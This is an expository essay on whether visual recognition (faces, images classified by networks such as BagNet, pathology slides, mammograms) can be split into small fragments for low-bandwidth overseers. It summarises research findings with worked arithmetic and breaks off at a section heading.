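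Field and colleagues suggested that the visual system finds the path by linking neighbours. In their proposed "association field", a cell that responds to a dash supports nearby cells whose dashes would continue it along a smooth curve. This is a form of message passing, and the messages can be tiny. To decide whether two dashes fit together, a worker needs the direction of each and the direction from one to the other. If the workers measure to the nearest 5 degrees, the number of possible inputs is

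36 × 36 × 72 = 93,312

which is about a thousandth of the 10^8 that Christiano considered safe. Other workers could then join the pairs into longer chains, much as the workers on a spiral pass labels along it. Good continuation, one of the classic Gestalt effects, is therefore among the easier ones to divide into small steps.

### What the rest of a face adds

Faces are the usual example of something people recognise only as a whole. Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987), in *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. When they aligned the halves, the two seemed to fuse into an unfamiliar face, and viewers found it harder to identify the people in the picture. This interference disappeared when the picture was upside down or the halves were out of line.

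In this composite effect, the bottom half of the face interferes with recognising the top half. Neither missing information nor memory can explain the effect, because the viewer sees the top half in full and has no fragments to remember. A worker who saw only the top half would probably identify it faster than someone who saw the whole picture, so seeing only a fragment can protect a worker from misleading surroundings. *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces* (Quinn, Burton and Andrews, 2025) extended the effect to faces cut from top to bottom, so it does not depend on keeping the left and right sides of a face together.

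In other experiments, the surroundings help. In 1993, Tanaka and Farah taught people the names of several faces, then asked them which of two noses, for example, belonged to a particular person. Sometimes the noses appeared alone, and sometimes they appeared in two complete faces that were otherwise identical. The rest of the face could not by itself show which answer was right, but seeing it still helped people choose correctly. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) give the results, along with those for the same test on houses.

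| What people had to recognise | Part shown alone | Part shown in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a face | 65% | 77% |
| Part of a house | 81% | 79% |

Tanaka and Farah took this part-whole effect as evidence that people store a face as a whole and a house as a collection of parts. Behrmann and colleagues agree that people process faces as wholes, but doubt that they do so by comparing each face with a unified template.

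Critics have offered other explanations. *Holistic and featural processing's link to face recognition varies by individual and task* (2023) points out that people in the part-whole test always learn complete faces, and that memory generally works better when the test resembles what they learned. A complete face also contains more information than a nose. But people learned complete houses too and gained nothing from seeing them again, so neither point fully explains the difference. Another possible cause is that surroundings help most when a part is hard to recognise. People recognised isolated parts of houses much more easily than isolated parts of faces.

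The composite effect is also difficult to interpret. Some researchers have found that people who are more susceptible to it recognise faces better, while others have found little or no connection. Many people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising faces, experience the illusion normally. If the illusion measured the skill behind ordinary face recognition, they should be less susceptible. Murphy and Cook explain in *Revealing the mechanisms of human face perception using dynamic apertures* (2017) that the measured effect also changes with a small gap between the halves, a slight expression in the half viewers are supposed to ignore, and the viewers' strategy.

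Upside-down faces are the standard control in this research. They contain the same information as upright faces, but people have had little practice with them. McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, argue for including them because the illusions that reveal whole-face processing occur only in upright faces. But other experimenters have found a weaker but still significant composite effect in inverted faces, so turning a face upside down may not completely prevent whole-face processing.

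### Faces through a moving window

A moving window tests more directly whether the skill depends on seeing the whole face at once. If people read upright faces as wholes and inverted faces piece by piece, a window should make upright faces much harder to recognise but have little effect on inverted ones.

An experiment by Van Belle and colleagues in 2010 seemed to confirm this. Sixteen people saw a face for one second and then chose the matching face from a pair. Turning the faces upside down made people much less accurate when they saw the pair in full, but made no significant difference when they saw it through a small window that followed their gaze. But viewers using the window often fixed their eyes on the top of the nose, perhaps because they were trying to see both eyes at once, which the window was too small to show. Because each viewer controlled the window, different viewers also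 saw different fragments.

Murphy and Cook took this control away. In each of twelve experiments, 16 people saw faces either whole for one second or through a horizontal window, an eighth of the face's height, that took six seconds to cross the face. Each face was a blend of two images in varying proportions, and viewers had to decide, for instance, whether it looked more like George W. Bush or Bill Clinton. The window made people less precise in judging both upright and upside-down faces, and it never reduced precision significantly more for upright faces.

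The harm also depended on what people were asked to judge. The window clearly impaired judgments of identity, age and sex, but for two of the three pairs of expressions it made no significant difference to judgments of upright faces. People may be able to recognise a smile or a look of disgust from a small area of the face.

Murphy, Gray and Cook (2020), in *Inverted faces benefit from whole-face processing*, then found out why the earlier results disagreed. They asked 20 people in each of four experiments to judge whether a face was male or female. They measured performance with a standard index of sensitivity,

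d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of female faces that a viewer calls female, F is the share of male faces that the viewer wrongly calls female, and z converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. A viewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. If the viewer makes both kinds of error equally often, a d′ of 0.8 means about 66% correct answers and a d′ of 1.8 means about 82%.

Whole faces appeared for 0.48 seconds, while the window took 7.2 seconds to cross a face, 15 times as long. In the first two experiments, the upright and inverted faces were the same images. Viewers scored about 1.8 on whole upright faces but about 0.8 on whole inverted ones, so their scores on inverted faces had much less room to fall. In the other two experiments, Murphy and colleagues made the sex of the inverted faces more obvious, so that viewers judged whole faces about equally well in both orientations. The table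 shows how much d′ fell when viewers used the window, averaged over the two directions in which it moved.

| Window | Inverted faces | Loss for upright faces | Loss for inverted faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide strip, moving up or down | Same images | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Tall strip, moving sideways | Same images | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Wide strip, moving up or down | Made easier | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Tall strip, moving sideways | Made easier | 0.86 | 0.72 |

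Once the difficulty was matched, the difference between upright and inverted faces was no longer statistically significant. With the wide strip, the difference came close to significance and performance still dropped more for upright faces, so with only 20 viewers, a small special advantage for whole upright faces remains possible. But most of the loss also occurs with inverted faces, which people have hardly practised on, so a trained skill that works only on whole upright faces cannot explain most of it.

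A reviewer objected that the upright faces, blends that looked only slightly male or female, might have led viewers to look for small details instead of taking in the whole face. Murphy and colleagues replied that the same upright images had produced the expected pattern in the first two experiments, and that the pattern changed only when they made the inverted faces easier.

Training does help, apparently by improving how people read the parts of a picture. In the first two experiments, people looking through the window judged upright faces much better than inverted ones, even when the window was a tall strip too narrow to show both eyes together. A worker who has spent a lifetime looking at upright faces may therefore keep much of that skill when shown only a strip of one, provided the strip is the right way up.

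### Memory for what has gone past

The window eventually showed every part of the face, and viewers lost accuracy even on unfamiliar orientations, so the most likely remaining explanation is that they failed to join the parts. In most of Murphy and Cook's experiments the covered area was black, and viewers might have held an image of the earlier strips against it. In three others, Murphy and Cook filled the area with a busy pattern of high-contrast ellipses to disrupt any such image. The results hardly changed. Either the pattern failed to disrupt visual memory, or viewers relied on something more abstract than a picture of the earlier strips, such as a running impression of how male the face looked.

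Marina Dubova and Arseny Moskvichev give clearer evidence about memory in *The role of active perception and naming in sameness comparison* (2025). They asked people whether two blurred images were identical, and let them see only an isolated section at a time. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where both work, people often switched back and forth between the images, especially when the images were hard to tell apart. When the experimenters prevented switching, people became slower and less accurate.

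The images contained the same information whether or not viewers could switch between them, and comparing arbitrary images does not depend on recognising a familiar whole. The difference was how much viewers had to remember. A viewer who can look back needs to remember only one detail for a moment, while a viewer who cannot has to remember a description of the whole first image when looking at the second.

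Some people who could not switch tried to remember details by describing them aloud. This kept them accurate only when the images were easy to put into words. Workers who send each other written messages would face the same limit. They could report that a shape has three points, but they would struggle to describe the slight differences between Wei Dai's two lookalikes. Sending a small piece of the image would avoid the need for words, but it would use much more of a low-bandwidth overseer's allowance.

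### One moving viewer and many separate workers

In all the moving-window experiments, the viewer can use each fragment to interpret the next, but workers who each see one fragment and vote cannot. A viewer who has seen an ear, for example, knows roughly where to expect an eye. In one of the matched experiments by Murphy and colleagues, viewers lost 0.70 of d′ when the strip moved down an upright face and 1.03 when it moved up. Seeing the eyes first seems to have helped them interpret the rest.

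Separate workers also have an advantage, which is that a combiner does not forget. Whether it could make up for the lack of a shared memory depends on how much evidence the parts contain when people see them alone. Gold, Mundy and Tjan (2012) measured this in *The perception of a face is no more than the sum of its parts*. They tested how well people could identify faces from single features and from the features together. If a viewer combines independent evidence from the parts perfectly, the sensitivities add up as

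S_whole² = S_left eye² + S_right eye² + S_nose² + S_mouth²

People who saw the whole set did no better than this formula allows. Shen and Palmeri responded in *The perception of a face can be greater than the sum of its parts* (2015) that this result does not always hold. Where it does, workers who each saw one feature could in theory match a viewer who saw them all, if they reported how strong their evidence was and whoever combined the reports weighted them correctly.

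Suppose eight workers each see a different strip of a face and judge whether it is male or female. If their evidence is independent and equally good, the same rule implies that each worker needs a d′ of only about 0.64, or 63% correct, for the group to match the d′ of 1.8 for the whole face. Nobody seems to have run this version of the experiment. Workers who reached that level would together outperform the single viewer behind the window, who saw the same strips but scored only about 1.0.

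The rule cannot make voting work for the winding path of dashes, because a worker who sees only one dash has a sensitivity of zero, and adding more such workers still gives a sum of zero. People who see the whole display find the path easily, so their performance in that task cannot be explained by adding up their sensitivity to each dash alone.

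## Neural networks that classify images by adding up patches

Adding up evidence from separate fragments cannot reveal a path of scattered dashes, but it works well on ordinary photographs if a neural network scores each fragment. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that scores each small patch of a photograph separately and then averages the scores.

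BagNet is a modified version of ResNet-50, a standard image network. In an ordinary ResNet, layer after layer combines neighbouring points, so the last layers draw on most of the picture. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of these steps with steps that work on one point at a time. This limited each output to a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. If e_i(c) is the evidence that patch i provides for class c, and there are n patches, the score of that class is

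E(c) = [e_1(c) + e_2(c) + … + e_n(c)] / n

and the class with the highest score wins. This is almost the same vote that Parikh used, and it ignores the position of every patch.

Brendel and Bethge tested BagNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of the picture, BagNet scored 80.5%, matching AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough. With 33-pixel patches it scored 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, a popular network that has access to the whole picture. The best older programs that counted local features had reached about 75%.

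Brendel and Bethge also tested whether BagNet needs to use the strength of each patch's evidence. They replaced every score with a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it passed a threshold, and the best thresholds kept top-5 accuracy within three or four percentage points of the original. Dividing the work among patches did not make classification faster, since BagNet processed about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

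Networks that use the whole picture have since moved further ahead. The 33-pixel BagNet's first guess is right 61.3% of the time. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.1% for one version of DINOv2, a more recent network. The best networks now outperform people on ImageNet, and researchers use harder or stranger pictures to find their weaknesses.

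### Why single patches are often enough

Many classes have a telltale part that fits inside one patch. Brendel and Bethge searched for the patches that gave BagNet the most evidence for each class. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. Its best evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to be photographed holding it up.

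A person who saw only that patch would probably say "hand". BagNet had learned from labelled photographs which classes tend to contain fingers, which may be one reason it did much better than people who label single squares. This knowledge is unreliable outside that collection of photographs, since a tench in a river has no fingers around it. Brendel and Bethge expected networks that depend on such clues to fail on cartoons, which lack the usual fur and other textures.

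Individual patches can also explain BagNet's mistakes. It classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because slices of green cucumber in the picture had apple-like edges, and a miniskirt as a book jacket because the picture contained prominent letters. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum trained a network that classifies a picture from its single most informative patch. When the patches were small, the network often failed to recognise one of two similar classes, such as cars and trucks, apparently because their wheels looked the same.

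Averaging also takes no account of whether the parts belong together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. To test whether ordinary networks also add up separate parts, they covered several squares of a picture one at a time, then all at once. If a network only adds up evidence, the effect of covering all the squares together should equal the sum of the separate effects. VGG-16 came close to this when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more.

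VGG-16 also didn't need most of the spatial arrangement in a picture. When a program scrambled pictures into textures, which people find very hard to recognise, its top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. So in 2019 some networks with access to the whole picture still classified it much as if they were adding up evidence from separate patches.

### A global task with a local shortcut

A network may succeed at a task that seems to require the whole picture without using the whole picture. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a test of whether people and networks can tell if an outline is closed. Each image contained one main outline of three to nine straight edges, either closed or open, and several loose lines as distractions. People answered correctly 88.4% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the task scored 99.95%, which might suggest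 that it had learned to follow the outline all the way round.

The experimenters then trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which cannot follow a long outline, and it still scored close to 90% by using a shortcut. The edges of the distracting lines were all too long to fit inside one patch, while an open outline could have a short edge with a loose end. A patch containing such an edge was therefore a sign that the outline was open.

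This does not contradict Minsky and Papert's proof that a vote among small windows cannot decide whether a figure is connected. The proof covers every possible figure, but a test set contains only the figures that some program drew. Any regularity in how that program draws may produce local features that indicate whether a figure is connected.

ResNet-50 apparently did not depend on this particular shortcut. When the experimenters added distracting lines with shorter edges, BagNet failed but ResNet-50 did not. But ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines, which doesn't affect whether an outline is closed. If a local network succeeds at a task, the task can be done without the whole picture, but another network may do it differently.

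### Slides cut into thousands of tiles

Recognition from patches is a routine method in medicine. Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a digital scan of a slide can be more than 100,000 pixels on each side. This is far too large to feed into an ordinary image network, so programs cut the scan into tiles, often tens of thousands of them.

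Hospital records usually give a diagnosis for the slide but do not say which tiles contain the tumour. Multiple-instance learning is a way to train a classifier under these conditions, when only the whole has a label. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, state the usual assumption as follows. Let y_k be 1 if tile k contains cancer and 0 if it does not. The label of the slide is then

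Y = the largest of y_1, y_2, …, y_n

so a slide is positive if any tile is positive. The training program knows Y but none of the y_k.

The simplest way to combine tile scores is to give the slide the score of its most suspicious tile. This method is hard to train because the network learns from only one tile per slide. Averaging the scores uses every tile, but a small tumour barely changes the average, and a tumour may occupy less than 1% of the tissue. Averaging works for BagNet because an object usually fills much of a photograph.

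Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling, in which the combiner learns how much weight each tile deserves. A network first turns tile k into a list of numbers, h_k, that describes its appearance. A second, smaller network turns that description into a relevance score, s_k. The weights and the description of the whole slide are

a_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)]

z = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_n h_n

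and a final classifier makes the diagnosis from z. The weights always add up to 1, so one very relevant tile can outweigh thousands of dull ones.

They demonstrated the method on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9. The network learned only from the bag labels, but in an example with 13 digits it gave high weights to all the 9s. They then tested the method on small collections of tissue images, 58 of breast and 100 of colon. The table shows the percentage of images that each combiner classified correctly.

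| Combiner | Breast tissue | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tile score | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Average tile score | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Average tile description | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Attention pooling | 74.5 | 90.4 |

In both collections, an image is by definition positive if any of its tiles is positive, yet the combiner that applies this rule did worst on breast tissue. The rule is right when workers make no mistakes, but it can be a poor choice when they do. Averaging the tiles' descriptions beat averaging their scores on both collections, which favours having workers send descriptions rather than verdicts. Attention clearly beat averaging descriptions only on colon tissue.

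Attention pooling acts partly as a selector, because it weights each tile using the descriptions of all the tiles. It is still like a vote in that shuffling the tiles does not change the result, since neither the weights nor the descriptions depend on where a tile came from.

In *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019) trained accurate classifiers at a much larger scale using only slide labels. They collected 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, including some with folds, air bubbles and blurred areas. During training, the network scored every tile, then learned from the most suspicious ones in each slide.

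Campanella and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scoring each slide by its highest-scoring tile, the network reached 0.986 for both prostate cancer and a common skin cancer, and 0.965 for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They estimated that pathologists could skip 65–75% of slides without missing a cancer. Good results required about 10,000 slides, far more than most hospitals had collected.

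### The arithmetic of false alarms

A combiner that flags a slide because of one suspicious tile needs extremely reliable tiles. Suppose a clean slide has n tiles, and the classifier wrongly flags each with probability p. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the slide escapes without a false alarm is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a slide is flagged if any of its tiles is flagged, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of clean tiles, with independent errors. A clean slide of 10,000 tiles then has a 0.999^10,000 chance of passing, which is about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean slides, the classifier could make only about one mistake in 195,000 clean tiles.

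Real mistakes are not independent. A fold in the tissue may cause errors in many neighbouring tiles of one slide and none in another, so more clean slides would pass than the formula predicts. But Campanella and colleagues warn that one spurious tile can still change the result for the whole slide. Their training method addresses this by teaching the network to lower the score of the most suspicious tile in a clean slide, which is by definition the worst false alarm.

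Another remedy is to flag a slide only if it has several suspicious tiles. In the same example, a clean slide has ten false alarms on average. If the combiner requires at least 20 suspicious tiles, it wrongly flags about 0.3% of clean slides. But it would also miss most small tumours. Even if the classifier detects all five tiles of a five-tile tumour, the slide reaches 20 only when there are at least 15 false alarms. This happens about 8% of the time, so the combiner would miss about 92% of such tumours.

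Campanella and colleagues found the same trade-off. They trained a second program to judge slides from the overall pattern of tile scores. It greatly reduced false alarms for prostate cancer but missed too many cancers. A different combiner, which processed the descriptions of the most suspicious tiles one after another, raised the AUC for prostate cancer from 0.986 to 0.991. It made no significant difference for the other two cancers.

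### Whether tiles need to know their neighbours

Modern slide programs start with much better descriptions of each tile, from networks trained on large collections of tissue images. Some can also answer questions in words. *ALPaCA* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting the Llama language model to whole slides. Attention pooling remains a standard way to combine the tiles.

Some diagnoses should depend on how tissue is arranged across tiles. Pathologists grade prostate cancer partly by how its cells form glands, and one type of breast cancer tends to grow in single-file strands. Many newer programs therefore use information from other tiles when processing each one. *MambaMIL+* (2025) reports that adding context through overlapping tiles helped almost every method tested.

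A program given this information may not use it. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) shuffled the tiles' positions but kept every tile description the same. On a collection of breast cancer slides, the AUC of several strong programs hardly changed. These programs seemed to measure which kinds of tissue a slide contained and ignore how the tissue was arranged.

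A longer study by Li and other colleagues later in the year is more cautious about the shuffling test. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some programs never receive the true positions, so shuffling the positions cannot affect their answers. Unchanged answers from these programs are therefore not a failure to learn from the arrangement.

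For programs that do have access, Li and colleagues suspect that training takes the easier route. Suppose a program adds a score for tissue types to a score for arrangement, and converts the total into a probability of cancer, p. With Y equal to 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise, the correction that reaches the arrangement part during training is proportional to

p − Y

If the tissue types alone already give a cancer slide a probability of 0.9, the arrangement part receives only a fifth of the correction it would get at 0.5, so it may learn very little.

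To fix this, they train the tissue-type part first and then freeze it. The arrangement part, in which each tile exchanges information with its eight nearest neighbours over two rounds, then learns to correct the remaining errors. On an artificial task where only the arrangement mattered, this raised the AUC from 0.684, when both parts of the same program learned together, to 0.987.

The gains on real slides were smaller. Average results improved on eight of nine collections, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. Some of the gain appeared even in versions that had no information about position, so part of it came from describing the tissue better. Breaking up the neighbourhoods removed most of the program's advantage over using tissue types alone. Arrangement therefore seems to improve accuracy, but a vote that ignores it already achieves most of that accuracy on these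 collections.

### Anagrams and broken outlines

A more direct test uses pairs of pictures that differ only in how the same parts are arranged. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. A network got credit for a pair only if it named both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

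They tested 86 networks, including the three BagNets. The table compares some of their scores with the percentage of ImageNet pictures each network classified correctly on its first guess.

| Network | ImageNet | Anagram pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4 | 2.8 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
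| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with text | 75.0 | 77.8 |

The BagNets did barely better than chance. They could have used the joins between pieces as another shortcut, since patches that straddle the joins look different in the two arrangements, but this evidently did not help much. The best networks did almost as well as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

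DINOv2-B/14 starts with patches 14 pixels wide, smaller than the 17-pixel BagNet's, so its advantage does not come from larger fragments. Its patches exchange information many times before the network produces an answer. When Doshi and colleagues limited some of these exchanges to patches at most two steps apart, the anagram score dropped sharply, especially when they limited exchanges in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when they allowed only exchanges between more distant patches.

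Being able to pass information between distant patches is not enough to make a network use their arrangement. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels can also do this, but it solved less than a third as many anagrams as the SigLIP network, which has nearly the same ImageNet score. If textures and distinctive parts already identify the object in ordinary photographs, training on them does little to make a network learn about arrangement.

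Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, removed those easier clues by reducing pictures of 12 kinds of everyday object, such as a pan or a boot, to outlines made of short dashes or dots. They then deleted some of the pieces. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. With only 35% of the pieces left, they were still right about half the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

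Most of the networks did barely better than chance without extra training for the task. A little training on broken outlines helped, but on average the networks still did worse than people. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without any extra training. Across 1,038 networks, the number of training images predicted success much better than the type of network did.

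Both people and networks did better with dashes than with dots. A dot shows only where the outline passes, while a dash also shows its direction, which makes it easier to tell which pieces belong together. Networks that gained more from the dashes also recognised broken outlines better overall. Lonnqvist and colleagues concluded that networks can learn to join up outlines from enough examples, without engineers designing them to do so.

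### The argument from small units

Brains and neural networks can be seen as recognising patterns from fragments. A neuron near the start of the visual system responds to a small part of the scene, and later neurons receive only signals from other neurons. A unit in an artificial network multiplies a few numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. The whole system can recognise a cat even though no single unit can. If units this simple can recognise patterns together, it seems that people who each see very little should be able to as well.

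This argument is correct about what is possible. ResNet-50 performs about four billion multiplications to classify one picture, and people could do them by hand. If engineers round the numbers to eight binary digits, a worker who multiplies two of them can receive only 65,536 different inputs, far below the 10^8 that Christiano considered safe. Workers can stay within the limit for additions by doing them digit by digit. Enough of Saunders' lookup tables could therefore recognise a cat by carrying out a trained network's arithmetic, even if each table is small.

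At ten seconds per multiplication, one person working without a break would need about 1,270 years for a single picture. Some networks would take far longer. Lonnqvist and colleagues list averages for different types of network, ranging from about 1.4 billion to 170 billion operations per picture.

A large enough crowd could finish much sooner. ResNet-50 has about 50 layers that have to run in order, and a unit adds up at most about 4,600 products. If workers add numbers in pairs, this takes 13 rounds after the multiplication. With about 120 million people, the whole calculation would take

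50 × 14 × 10 seconds = 7,000 seconds

or about two hours, if passing the results along took no time.

Obtaining the weights is the harder problem. ResNet-50 has about 25 million of them, and they contain everything the network has learned about cats. They were learned in training, not set by hand, and the workers would not understand them. Training is also arithmetic, so in principle a crowd could do it. But a standard run goes through 1.28 million labelled pictures 90 times, and training on each picture takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it. At ten seconds per multiplication, one person would need roughly 440 billion years.

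Even then, the crowd would have carried out the training without learning how to recognise a cat, just as people see without knowing how their neurons do it.

Checking the arithmetic would not reveal a fault in the weights. If someone changed them to make the network classify any animal with a small yellow square on its collar as a dog, every multiplication would still be correct.

The argument also gives little reason to favour voting. Brains and most modern networks pass information through many stages, and the anagrams show how much can be lost when patches are scored separately and averaged. BagNet doesn't combine information from different patches before scoring them, but its steps are easier for a person to judge. An overseer can see that it counted fingers as evidence for a tench and decide that fingers are a bad reason. The overseer still can't see how BagNet turned the pixels of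 that patch into evidence, because that process is hidden in its weights.

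## Reading mammograms, chest films and cervical smears from partial views

A radiologist, like a trained network, can reach a correct judgement without being able to show what it was based on. Psychologists study this by flashing a medical image too briefly for anyone to search it. In 1975, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists 20 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, for a fifth of a second each. The radiologists identified 70% of the abnormal films, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they liked. Kundel and Nodine concluded that radiologists start with an overall impression of the film, which reveals large departures from normal and guides their eyes to places that need checking.

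Researchers call this first impression the gist. Experiments on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, have found some of it in fragments too, even though a reader with no time to inspect any part would seem to rely on the whole image.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Evans, Haygood and colleagues, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), tested 49 breast radiologists, each of whom had read at least 3,000 cases in the previous year. Each image appeared for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate glances. The radiologists rated how likely it was to be abnormal. When they had seen more than a patch, they also clicked on an outline of the breast to mark the most likely location of an abnormality. The abnormalities were subtle masses and distortions averaging 18 millimetres across. Evans and colleagues left out obvious cancers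 and bright calcium deposits, which would have made the task too easy.

The table gives the radiologists' d′, the sensitivity index that Murphy and colleagues used for faces. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The last column converts d′ into the percentage of correct answers for a reader who makes both kinds of error equally often.

| What the radiologist saw | d′ | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with a lesion | 1.14 | 72 |
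| One breast with a lesion | 1.16 | 72 |
| The healthy breast opposite a lesion | 0.59 | 62 |
| A patch with a lesion at its centre | 1.47 | 77 |
| A patch from elsewhere in the same breast | 0.33 | 57 |
| A patch from the opposite breast | 0.40 | 58 |

The radiologists could tell that something was wrong but not where. When they saw both breasts, 21% of their clicks landed on the lesion, compared with 18% expected from random clicks. They also did better than chance with the opposite breast, which had no lesion.

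Evans and colleagues tested several explanations, including that radiologists notice when cancer makes the two breasts look different. When they paired breasts from different women to remove the natural symmetry, d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.66, but the radiologists still performed above chance. The radiologists did just as well with a single breast as with a natural pair, so symmetry may help but isn't necessary.

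Dense breast tissue is a known risk factor for cancer, so the radiologists might have been judging density. Two other radiologists rated the density of every image, and their ratings barely correlated with the first impressions. Density could still have played a part, because the signal from the opposite breast was no stronger than density ratings could have produced.

Radiologists reached a d′ of 0.97 on images filtered to keep only the fine detail, close to the 1.06 for unfiltered images. With only the coarse detail, d′ fell to 0.26. They therefore seem to respond to a fine texture in the tissue. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) supports this, because measurements of texture across the whole image could predict radiologists' first impressions.

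### A global signal that survives cutting

Connectedness is global because it depends on how distant parts of a figure relate, so a small window may contain no evidence of it. The gist of a mammogram appears to be global only in that it is spread throughout the tissue. Each part contains a little evidence, which a vote can collect.

The patches were 256 pixels wide and covered about an eighth of a breast. Evans and colleagues estimated what a reader could achieve by combining eight of them. If the patches provide independent evidence, the squares of their sensitivities add up, as they do for the features of a face, so the combined d′ is

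√8 × 0.33 = 0.93 or √8 × 0.40 = 1.13

depending on which breast the patches come from. Evans and colleagues noted that this is about as good as the radiologists' performance with whole breasts, and concluded that the weak local signals are strong enough, in principle, to account for the gist.

The comparison is too generous to the patches, because the whole breasts that scored about 1.1 contained lesions. A fairer comparison is with the whole opposite breast, which had no lesion and scored only 0.59, about half of the 1.13 that its patches predict. One possible reason is that the patches share their errors. A healthy woman whose tissue looks suspicious in one place probably looks suspicious in others. If n patches each have a sensitivity of d, and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of r, adding up the ratings gives

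combined d′ = n d / √(n + n(n − 1) r)

With eight patches and a d of 0.40 for each, a correlation of 0.38 between errors on different patches would produce the observed 0.59. At that correlation, no number of patches could raise the combined d above 0.65. The experiments cannot confirm that correlated errors explain the result, because each used different radiologists and a reader with half a second may not take in the whole breast. Separate workers would avoid the time limit but would still make correlated errors.

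The best score in the table came from a fragment. Radiologists did better with a patch centred on the lesion than with the whole breast, because they no longer had to find the lesion. But the experimenters knew where it was, so they acted as an informed selector, like the debaters who chose pixels for a judge. Workers who divided up a breast without that help would have one patch with a lesion and seven without. If a combiner simply added their ratings, d′ would be

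(1.47 + 7 × 0.33) / √8 = 1.34

with independent errors, slightly better than one radiologist who glimpses the whole breast. With a correlation of 0.38 it would be only 0.70. Averaging dilutes a small lesion here for the same reason that it dilutes a small tumour on a pathology slide.

Even these patches are too large for a low-bandwidth overseer. Each contains 65,536 pixels, more than 2,700 times Christiano's unsafe limit of 24. Radiologists also cannot say where the gist comes from, so they could not defend it in a debate by pointing to a pixel.

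### Signs of cancer before there is a lesion

If the gist does not depend on a lesion, it might appear before one develops. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*. They showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms, each of a single breast, for half a second each. Some came from women who had no visible sign of breast cancer at the time but later developed it.

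Brennan and colleagues measured performance by AUC, as Campanella and colleagues did for pathology slides. Guessing would score 0.5. The median reader scored 0.81 on visible cancers, roughly 0.65 on the healthy breast opposite a cancer, and 0.56 on images from before any cancer was visible. The signal in the early images was weak, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above chance on them, and removing the two most suspicious images did not eliminate the effect.

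In *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) looked for the signal three years before a cancer became visible. American radiologists, British radiologists and British radiographers who read mammograms all had a d′ of about 0.21, or 54% correct. Readers who had seen more cases that year did better. In an earlier experiment by Evans and other colleagues, people without medical training did no better than chance even with visible cancers, so the skill seems to come from practice.

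When Evans, Culpan and Wolfe mixed the early images with others that contained visible cancers, a further group of 18 readers could not detect the signal reliably, although the six most experienced could. The obvious cancers may have made everything else look normal by comparison. They were much more common in this experiment than in screening, where about three women in 1,000 have cancer.

More time does not seem to strengthen the impression. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference between radiologists who had half a second and those who had unlimited time. Software may eventually make better use of the signal, since commercial AI programs' mammogram scores may also reflect cancers that are years away, according to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (2024).

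### Chest films in six sections

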